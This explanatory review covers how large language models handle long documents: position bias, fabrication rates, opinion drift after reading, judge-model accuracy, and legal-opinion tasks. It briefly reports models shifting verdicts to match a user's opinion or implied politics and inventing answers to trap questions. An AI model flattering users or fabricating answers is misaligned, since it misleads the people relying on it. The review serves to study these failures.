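# Reliability of large language models on long documents: consistency, error propagation and sensitive content

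## How models handle long documents and how their failures are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies, courts, publishers and private users give them long documents and ask for a summary, a judgment, a translation, a rewrite or a copy without private details. Often nobody checks the result line by line, because they used a model to save that labour. The value of the work then depends on whether the model handles page 200 as accurately as page 1, and on what happens to a mistake once it is in the text.

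### Tokens, context windows and three ways through a long text

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English averages about four characters, and 100 tokens come to roughly 75 words. The ratio differs between languages, and two models may split the same sentence differently.

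The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The instructions, the document, the conversation so far and the model's own answer all count towards it. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, for the company's current Claude models. A single answer is limited to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words. These models can therefore read a very long novel in one request but would need several to write out a corrected copy.

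The simplest way to process a long document is in one pass, with the whole text and the instruction placed in the context window together. The alternative is chunking, in which software cuts the text into pieces, the model works on each piece separately, and a final step merges the results. When people revise a document over days or weeks, the model edits the file in one session, and a later session starts from the edited file with no memory of the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated this kind of work. It scored the model by having it undo each edit and comparing the result with the starting document.

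Chunking introduces problems of its own. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divided the losses into three sources: links between chunks that no single chunk contains, confusion that grows with the length of what the model reads, and faulty merging. One of their examples is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each chunk returns only its own second-smallest number, the merged answer can be wrong, because the correct number may be the smallest in its chunk. Each chunk therefore has to return its two smallest numbers. Similarly, a model that sees one chapter at a time cannot compare chapter 1 with chapter 30 to find a contradiction between them.

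Xu and colleagues found that on very long inputs a weaker model working in chunks could beat GPT-4o working in one pass, except where the answer depended heavily on links between chunks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy across a broad range of long tasks when they work in short contexts with frequent compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details and describes new software that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier windows.

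### Position and length

Models do not use all parts of a text equally, even when it fits in the context window. In the classic demonstration, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 20 short Wikipedia passages, about 3,000 tokens in all. One passage contained the answer. The other 19 were distractors (text that the task does not need), chosen to look relevant. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the passage with the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all, it answered 56.1% correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

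That effect is much smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a 20-document test on eight newer models in four languages. For GPT-5.2 in English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points, against 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo three years earlier. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 9.8 points in Spanish. Most models still did somewhat better at the two ends than in the middle, and letting a model reason at length before answering further reduced the differences between positions. Some of the improvement since GPT-3.5-Turbo may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents, and Liu and colleagues had found that random filler raised every model's accuracy.

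Other models still show the dip. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and all three were least accurate when the evidence lay near the middle. One proposed cause is the models' architecture. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derived mathematically that the usual architecture favours the start and end of a text before any training, and found that the first 100 training steps deepened the dip. The small gaps in GPT-5.2 suggest that later training can offset most of this bias. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes the bias as varying in shape and strength with the model, the task and the length of the text.

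Longer inputs can reduce performance even when the position of the relevant information does not. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the models could retrieve every relevant fact. Performance dropped similarly even when the evidence came directly before the question. As a remedy, the researchers proposed asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem.

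The best models have nearly solved the problem of finding a passage in a long document. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a retrieval test with eight hidden items in 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping track of changes is harder. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models were close to perfect at recall, but on tasks such as following balls under cups through a long series of swaps, they often did no better than a simple baseline such as guessing. The researchers told the models not to solve these tasks with code, so the scores understate what the same models can do with tools. But a contract with forty amendments poses much the same problem, and a short program can't easily process it.

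### Invented answers at three lengths

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how errors change with length in an unusually large study of 35 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), with more than 4,000 runs and 172 billion tokens. Roig used templates to turn a database of fictional facts into documents, so every question had a known answer. Some were trap questions about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The right response to these was to say that the information was missing. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model got wrong.

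The table gives this rate for six of the models at three input lengths. Each figure is the model's lowest at any temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
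| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

The lowest rates in the study were 1.19%, 3.19% and 10.25% at the three lengths, but these figures don't track a single model. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rates at the two shorter lengths and was not among the 11 of 35 models that ran at 200,000 tokens. Each model's row is a safer guide to the effect of length. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 performed equally at 32,000 tokens, so a test on short documents would not have distinguished them. With longer documents, Qwen3 Next got a little worse, while GLM 4.6 invented answers to more than two-thirds of the trap questions.

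A test of retrieval alone would also have missed the problem. Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of questions correctly when a single document held the answer, but invented answers to about half of the trap questions. Roig's figures cover English documents and open-weight models available at the end of 2025, so they do not apply to the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The figures are also based on the most favourable temperature for each model, so ordinary use of the same models would produce somewhat more invented answers.

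### Three questions about reliability

Besides single wrong answers, research on long documents covers consistency, what happens to an error after a model makes it, and the handling of sensitive material. A model is consistent if it gives compatible judgments or statements about the same matter at different points in a text, or when it does the same task twice. When material is violent, sexual, hateful or private, a model may process it as asked, refuse, add warnings or tone it down without saying so.

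Describing what happens to errors requires some terms. Suppose a model translates a thirty-chapter company history and, in chapter 1, gives the year the firm opened as 1978 instead of 1987.

- **Persistence** means that the error stays because nothing corrects it. Later chapters repeat 1978, and the reader has one false belief about the firm.
- **Accumulation** means that new errors join the old one. The model misspells a director's name in chapter 4 and drops a paragraph in chapter 9. The total damage grows, although the wrong date caused none of it.
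- **Amplification** means that earlier errors make new ones more likely. In chapter 12 the model works out the firm's 25th anniversary from the wrong date and puts it in 2003 instead of 2012.

Accumulation calls for checks throughout the document, while amplification makes an early check more useful than a late one. Telling them apart takes an experiment, because a difficult document may produce many errors at both the start and the end without the early ones causing the later ones. Researchers have to run the model on the same text with and without the early error and compare the later output.

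Errors can accumulate over a long document even when the model is very reliable on each part. If a document has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time would therefore produce a 100-part document with no errors only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per part, this rises to about 90%, and at 95% it falls below 1%.

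Real errors are often not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. If 1% of the parts are wrong across 100 documents of 100 parts each, the errors could all fall in one document, leaving 99 flawless, or fall one per document, leaving none flawless. The error rate can also change partway through, as it does with GLM 4.6. Yen and colleagues point out that missing a single update in a tracking task can invalidate the whole computation.

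### Measuring without an answer key

A program can check the answer to a quiz question, but a translated novel or a summary of a court file has thousands of acceptable versions. An expert might need weeks to list every error in one version, and would have to start again for the next model's. Researchers therefore build documents from known facts, as Roig did, plant known errors in real documents, or use human raters or a judge model, which is a language model that scores or labels text, including the output of other models. Judge models are cheap to run but can miss a great deal. When Laban and colleagues compared general-purpose similarity scores, including those of a GPT-5.4 judge, with checks built for each type of document, the general scores accounted for at most 25% of the variation in document damage.

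When a model has to find things in a document, such as names to remove or threats to report, recall and precision measure how well it does. Recall is the share of true cases that the model found, and precision is the share of flagged cases that were true. If a file contains 50 names and the model flags 60 words, 45 of them names, recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Neither number is enough alone, because a model that flagged every word would have 100% recall but very low precision. When removing private details, low recall is usually worse than low precision, because one missed name can identify a person.

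When a task requires judgment, researchers measure whether two raters agree. Raw agreement overstates their consistency when one label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 passages as violent, but only 5 passages are marked by both. They agree on 90 passages, 85 of which both consider harmless. Chance would produce agreement on about 82, since each rater calls 90% of the passages harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The same calculation works for a model and a human, or for two runs of one model.

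A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Roig ran every configuration eight times. Results varied even at temperature zero, which should remove the variation by making the model always take the most probable token. At that setting, Qwen3 235B-A22B had a fabrication rate of 24.01% on one server and 21.63% on another with the same hardware. A two-point gap between two models that each ran once could therefore be due entirely to this variation.

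## Whether a model's opinions change as it reads

When a model reaches the last chapter of a long report, its context window may still hold all the earlier ones, and anything in them can influence its next answer, even if the answer should not depend on it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with political and moral opinions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their views, gave them something long to read or discuss, and asked the same questions again. They use "belief" to mean only the side a model takes when asked or when it acts, and make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

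### How the study measured a change

The researchers recorded stated beliefs by having the model choose between two statements, such as supporting or opposing stricter gun control laws, and rate its agreement from 0 to 100. They recorded behaviour by giving the model a task in which each possible action implied a side. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, decided which side the action reflected. They repeated the questions and tasks after the reading or discussion. The main result is the percentage of answers that switched sides.

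The behaviour test is the weaker of the two measures. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. The judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, but an officer who wants looser laws might also turn away someone without the papers current law requires.

In the intentional conditions, a second model tried to change the first model's position in up to ten rounds of conversation. The two either debated freely or the persuader used one assigned technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected people. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline safety requests, and models disagreed on most of them from the start. GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% when the persuader relied on facts. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and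 27.2%. Stated answers changed early in the conversation, and actions kept changing throughout.

Pressure from a user can also change a model's opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined five-turn conversations with simulated users who held a firm opinion. In 44% of the conversations, the model began with a verdict that did not match the user's and ended with one that did.

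### What happened after reading

In the unintentional conditions, the model read a political text and summarised the parts that best captured its spirit, but nobody argued with the model. The 14 texts were each cut off at 80,000 words. Geng and colleagues classed seven as conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven as progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The 51 survey questions covered subjects including abortion, rent control and nuclear energy. In a separate research condition, the model searched the web for material about the same works and summarised what it found.

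After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0%, DeepSeek-V3.1 12.2% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. Web research changed fewer answers, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4.

The 27.2% figure for Grok 4 is an average over all 14 texts, both conservative and progressive. The model was not trained on these texts and only had them in its context window. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's lead author, incorrectly attributes a change of more than a quarter to "being trained on" conservative political philosophy. For the four closed models, the table gives separate averages for conservative and progressive texts, calculated from the study's results for each text. On the 0–100 scale, a positive number means movement away from the model's first position.

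| Model | Texts read | Stated answers changed | Movement on 0–100 scale | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Conservative | 15.1% | +6.1 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | Progressive | 5.6% | −0.5 | 9.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Conservative | 27.5% | +13.6 | 22.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Progressive | 9.3% | +2.1 | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conservative | 15.4% | +6.2 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Progressive | 10.6% | +2.1 | 25.7% |
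| Grok 4 | Conservative | 34.2% | +37.4 | 48.1% |
| Grok 4 | Progressive | 20.2% | −0.2 | 16.9% |

These averages do not always match the study's own summary, so the direction of the results is clearer than their exact size. The overall average is 10.4% for GPT-5's stated answers, compared with 13.5% in the summary, and 32.5% for Grok 4's actions, compared with 23.3% in the summary.

Conservative texts changed more answers than progressive ones in all four models. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the models began on the progressive side of most questions and had more room to move the other way. The near-zero movement on the scale after progressive texts fits that explanation, but it could also hide changes that cancelled out, because a progressive answer becoming firmer counts as negative and a conservative answer becoming weaker counts as positive.

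The effect varied widely between texts. GPT-5 changed 31.4% of its answers after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme for the US government, but only 2% (one of 51 questions) after reading Burke.

Changes in stated answers were only loosely related to changes in actions. Grok 4 changed both more after reading conservative texts than after reading progressive ones. But Gemini changed between a quarter and a third of its actions whichever kind of text it read, and 23.6% after web research, which suggests that much of this change had little to do with the reading. Even if a model changed similar numbers of answers and actions, that would not show that it acts on its new opinions, since the answers could change on one set of questions and the actions on another.

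### Longer and more coherent reading

To test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues gave the four closed models 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from each of four texts. The models generally changed more answers as they read more of the two conservative texts. With the two progressive texts, any change usually appeared early, and further reading added little. The researchers had picked these texts because they produced visible changes, so the pattern may not hold for an ordinary book. Longer extracts also contain more arguments, and the test cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of length.

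The evidence on coherence is weaker still. Continuous reading changed more stated answers than web research did. The researchers note that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and write brief summaries, but the two conditions differed in length and content as well as coherence.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested which sentences affected the model's answers. They took six texts and ten survey topics, and used a similarity score to find the sentences closest to each topic. They then either hid those sentences or showed the model only those sentences. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on this selected set. The figure was still 90% when the 200 closest sentences were hidden, which suggests that a book's general outlook can shift answers without specific facts about the topic.

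Geng and colleagues also concluded that the selected sentences alone had less effect than the full text. That holds for DeepSeek-V3.1, but Grok 4 still changed between 76.7% and 90% of its answers after reading only the selected sentences from conservative texts.

### How much would change without any reading

Several 2026 studies measured how often models change a judgment when someone simply asks again:

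- Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had chatbots score the effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice in a row with the same prompt. The two scores had opposite signs in under 1% of pairs for Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. Scores from consecutive days, when the items came in a different order, differed more.
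- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judge models compare pairs of answers repeatedly. About 14% of verdicts changed on average, and one question reached 56%.
- *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) put identical personality-questionnaire items to 50 models twice, and 70.5% of the paired answers matched exactly. Such items offer several grades of agreement, so an exact match is harder to achieve than the same choice between two sides.

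The background rate therefore depends heavily on the task and the model. Geng and colleagues did not measure it for their own questions. Their significance tests compared the share of changed answers with zero, but a share can't fall below zero, so random variation alone could produce a significant result. The study also gives only one starting profile for each model, so if the first answer to a question was a fluke, that question could count as changed after every text.

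The gap in GPT-5's results, 15% for conservative texts and 6% for progressive ones, is better evidence that content matters, because repetition should affect both groups about equally. The gaps for Claude and Grok 4 are larger still. Gemini's changes in stated answers, at 15.4% and 10.6%, are harder to tell from ordinary variation.

Repeating a question with no added text does not control for the effect of having read something long. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends adding random text of the same length as a control, to separate the effect of content from that of length. Even neutral text on a relevant subject can shift a model's opinion. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, found that neutral passages about working arrangements raised five models' preference for remote work by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

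### When a change is justified

People often give a model a document to inform its judgment, so its answers should sometimes change as it reads. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds that a factual claim is true should equal the odds before reading, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives odds of 3 to 1 that a company's accounts are sound, then finds a letter that is twice as likely to exist if the accounts are unsound. The odds should fall to 3 to 2, which lowers the probability from 75% to 60%. A letter equally likely in both cases should not change the odds. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable models follow this rule more closely.

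Drift is a change of opinion that the new material does not justify. Political opinions are a poor test for it because they depend on values as well as facts, and a good argument in a book may justify a change. The model may also treat the text as a clue about what answer the user wants. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) found that ten models moved towards the political position implied by a user's wording, assumptions or stated ideology. A model that has just summarised a conservative book could be responding to the book in a similar way.

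Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem with tasks that had one correct answer. Five open-weight models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading a review of something irrelevant, such as the packaging. Reviews increased the probability of choosing a disqualified product by 13.5 percentage points. Reading about a product seemed to make the models more likely to choose it, even if the review was negative. Praise for the inferior product raised its probability of being chosen by 19.2 points, and criticism raised it by 17.1. A reasonable use of evidence can't explain why criticism of irrelevant packaging would make a model more likely to choose the product.

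The same researchers tested three closed models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, on 24 everyday workplace decisions. Without a passage, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time. After reading an account of failures elsewhere, it chose that option in under 1% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted about 40 points towards caution after reading accounts of failure and 42 points away from it after reading accounts of success. Each figure comes from repeated samples with and without the passage, so chance is unlikely to explain the shifts.

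However, some extra caution after reading about failures may be sensible. The closed models also did not take the tests that have correct answers, ran with reasoning turned off, and read only short passages. The results show that 2026 models remain sensitive to what they have just read, but these results are not a replication of the book-length test.

### Rating every chapter by the same standard

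Suppose a model rates each of 30 chapters in a government report from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supports the conclusions. Lowering the rating for chapter 3 is justified if chapter 20 reveals that the survey behind chapter 3 had only 40 respondents. But if the model gives chapter 21 a 4 only because the earlier chapters were poor, its standard has become more lenient.

Geng and colleagues' percentages are weak evidence of how often a model's judgments would shift as it applies a written standard to one passage after another. Their models took sides on political questions instead, and the texts had a strong political outlook, which most reports lack.

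Grading student work is a closer match. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports separately, then in a running conversation that kept all the earlier submissions and grades. The running conversation changed the grades significantly. It also changed the ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the separate and running rankings agreed at 0.37 with the reports in alphabetical order and 0.51 in reverse order. When the same model repeatedly graded the full set of 180 reports separately, agreement never fell below 0.67. Separate grading also matched human graders better at picking out weak reports, but the percentages correspond to about five out of twelve found, against four and three in the running conversations, and that difference is too small to be conclusive.

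*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The majority verdict over ten runs changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Judgments shifted about twice as much on items the model was already unsure about as on clear ones, and five earlier judgments had about the same effect as 50. In a smaller test with two models, replacing the earlier judgments with unrelated factual questions greatly reduced the shift, so for those two models, at least, earlier judgments seem to matter more than the length of the conversation. On this evidence, chapter ratings could begin to drift by chapter 6, with borderline chapters affected most.

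Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item. For the government report, the model would rate one chapter against the written standard several times, each time in a fresh context, to show how much the rating varies by itself. Rating the same chapter after the others then shows whether the earlier text changes the rating beyond that variation. As with chunking, a model rating chapter 3 alone misses the flaw revealed in chapter 20. Zheng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which one step collects the relevant facts with their sources and a separate step makes the decision from those alone. They have not tested it, and the collecting step could leave out or distort an important fact.

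## Models as judges of long reports and legal opinions

Rating each chapter in a fresh context keeps one rating from influencing the next, but each rating can still be wrong. Companies and researchers use judge models to grade research reports, surveys and other texts that few people have time to read in full. Most evidence on how well these models judge comes from short texts. In seven earlier benchmarks, the average text length ranged from 94 to 446 tokens, or roughly 70 to 335 words.

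To judge a long report rather than a short answer, a model must also assess whether the report is well organised, whether its sections agree with each other, and whether it covers each subtopic in enough depth. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with LongJudgeBench, a benchmark whose texts average about 9,250 tokens.

### How LongJudgeBench works

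The benchmark combines six sets of texts that people had already scored, compared or ranked. Depending on the set, the judge model scores one text at a time, picks the better of two, or ranks four. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over all the models and settings tested.

| Task | Format | Median length in tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | One at a time | 9,605 | 64.6% |
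| Research reports with tables and figures | One at a time | 9,610 | 44.6% |
| Scientific surveys | Ranking of four | 35,949 | 56.5% on structure, 53.8% on content |
| Creative writing | Pairs | 2,179 | 57.8% |
| Long reasoning with a right or wrong final answer | One at a time | 1,693 | 67.4% |
| Medical reviews, judged for insight | Pairs | 4,516 | 49.8% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task is the share of answers that the model correctly labelled right or wrong. On the other tasks, it is the share of pairs in which the model and the human experts preferred the same text. When a model scored reports one at a time, Chen and colleagues compared its scores for reports on the same question.

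This method counts a tie as an error unless the experts' scores were also tied, so 50% is a misleading baseline for the scored reports. On the reports with tables and figures, most accuracy figures were below 50%, even though every model's ranking correlated positively with the experts'. Tied scores are a likely reason. In a separate test on short answers, Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that when models scored 16 answers from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 typically shared the top score. A scale from 1 to 100 reduced this to between two and four, and the models became much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

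### How often the models agreed with experts

The next table shows each model's average accuracy in four settings. In the first, the model received only the task and the text. In the others, it also received a rubric (a list of criteria), reference material such as the correct answer or an expert's report, or both. The averages leave out creative writing, which has no suitable reference, so that all four columns cover the same tasks.

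| Model | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 53.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 47.4% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.9% | 52.5% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
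| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.4% | 55.5% |

Even in the best case, about one judgment in three differed from the experts'. References raised average accuracy by six points, but about three-quarters of that gain came from the reasoning task, which has the shortest texts. Seeing the correct answer raised accuracy on that task from 54.9% to 81.7%. On the remaining tasks, references added only about two points.

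Rubrics helped most with plain-text research reports, where accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.8%. The experts who scored those reports agreed with one another only 68% of the time, so there may be less room for improvement than the 70.8% figure suggests. Rubrics reduced accuracy on medical reviews and on the content of surveys. Using a rubric and a reference together could also reduce accuracy. Qwen3-Max judged survey structure with 82.1% accuracy when it had only a reference, but 49.6% when it had both.

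GPT-5.2's average was low, but its scores varied widely between tasks. Without help, it was the best model at checking final answers, scoring 70.9%. But when it ranked surveys by content, its order tended to run opposite to the experts' in all four settings. The benchmark did not include Claude, Gemini or any GPT model newer than 5.2, so it does not measure how well the strongest current models judge long reports.

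Chen and colleagues sorted each set of texts into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger models without help. Accuracy generally fell with length for surveys, reasoning and the reports with tables and figures. But it peaked in the second-shortest group for plain-text reports, and some models did better on longer creative writing, so length alone does not explain the errors.

Two cases show how a long report can mislead a judge. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered general simulation methods and only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the other, a user asked about a new communication protocol called Streamable HTTP, and the report described a different streaming technology.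 Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

The order of the texts also affected the verdict. Chen and colleagues showed each pair of medical reviews in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different review each time. This happened in 55.6% of pairs for GPT-5.2 and 23.3% for Kimi-K2.6. Kimi also had the lowest rate on creative writing, 10.6%, but its verdicts there agreed with people's only 55.9% of the time.

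### Short answers about long documents

Sometimes a model must read a long document to judge a short text, as when it compares two answers to a question about a contract. LongRewardBench tests this with seven kinds of task. Subramanian used 243 of its items to compare general-purpose language models with decision models such as Jev, which give each option a probability and write no text.

The smallest decision model, Kev-4B, could not take inputs longer than about 65,000 tokens, so the table covers only the 216 items within that limit. Random guessing would score 50%.

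| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |

Kev-4B performed about as well as the larger models at 4,000 tokens, but dropped from 46 correct answers out of 59 to 35 out of 59 in the next length group. GPT-5.6 averaged 81%, and its results ranged from 72.9% to 88.9% with no steady decline. The longest group is too small to support a conclusion. It had only 17 items, and eight were too long for Kev-4B, so each of the remaining nine answers changes that model's result by 11 points.

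The comparison also shows that results on short texts are a poor guide to results on long ones. With reasoning turned on, Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of short answers, but 71.8% on all 243 long items. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% and 82.7%. For these figures, the models received each pair of answers in only one order, so some of the gap could come from a bias toward the first or second answer.

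### Finding sentences that contradict each other

To check whether the sections of a report agree, a model has to connect statements that may be many pages apart. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic version of this skill on 449 documents in which one sentence contradicted something else in the text, such as a kidney donor's age, and 442 without contradictions. The model had to identify whether each document contained a contradiction and quote the sentences involved.

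Tan and colleagues scored the evidence separately because a correct "yes" is of little use if the model quotes the wrong sentences. Recall is the share of altered sentences that the model quoted, and precision is the share of quoted sentences that had been altered. A third measure, the evidence hit, requires the model to quote every altered sentence.

If a document has two altered sentences and the model quotes four sentences, including one of the two, it gets no hit, 50% recall and 25% precision. A contradiction involves at least two sentences, but the answer key lists only the altered one, so a model that correctly quotes the altered sentence and one it contradicts gets only 50% precision.

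GPT-4o detected a contradiction in 76.3% of the documents that had one, but quoted the altered sentence in only 53.6%. It also reported contradictions in 39.9% of the documents that had none. Asking it to review its own answer cut these false alarms to 14.4%, but it also missed more real contradictions.

Tan and colleagues then joined documents in pairs to create texts with two altered sentences. GPT-4o flagged 87.7% of these texts but never quoted both altered sentences. It quoted about two sentences per text on average, which suggests it usually stopped after reporting one contradiction.

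To remedy this, the researchers deleted the quoted sentences and asked again, repeating until the model found nothing more. The share of documents with both altered sentences quoted rose from zero to 35.1%, but the model now quoted nearly eight sentences per document. A final step meant to filter out irrelevant sentences lowered the share to 5.4%. The unfiltered list is more useful to a reader who can check eight sentences.

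These results probably understate what current models can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. But the original documents averaged only 38 sentences and the joined ones 76, and a contradiction between chapters of a long report could be harder to find.

### Recognising that a court has overruled a precedent

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models much longer texts, US Supreme Court opinions with a median length of 17,607 words. In each opinion, the court explicitly overruled at least one earlier decision, meaning that courts should no longer follow it. The dataset contained 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases.

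The researchers asked three questions: which case or cases the opinion overruled, whether it overruled a particular case, and whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. The correct answer to the last question was always no, because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
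|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case correctly for 173 pairs but, when asked directly, confirmed the overruling for only 100. It therefore failed to confirm the overruling for at least 73 pairs where it could name the case. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times, but it wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. A lawyer would know to check an "unknown" but would have no warning that a confident denial was wrong.

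The models scored 100% on the reversed question, but they could have done so without understanding the opinions, either by comparing two dates or by answering "false" every time.

When models named the wrong case, they sometimes chose one that the opinion only mentioned, or invented one. They also left out cases when an opinion overruled several. GPT-5's accuracy at naming cases fell from 82.5% for opinions since 1954 to 35.3% for those before 1882, although the older group had only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar legal language. The models may also have done better on modern opinions because they had learned about well-known cases in training. None of the three tasks tested for this by withholding the opinion. All the models date from 2025.

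### Why checking single facts is not enough

A GPT-4o judge marked the open-ended answers in the legal study. In a 10% sample, its marks matched a human expert's 98% of the time. But the judge only had to decide whether two case names referred to the same case, without reading the opinion, so this agreement doesn't measure how well it can judge a legal opinion.

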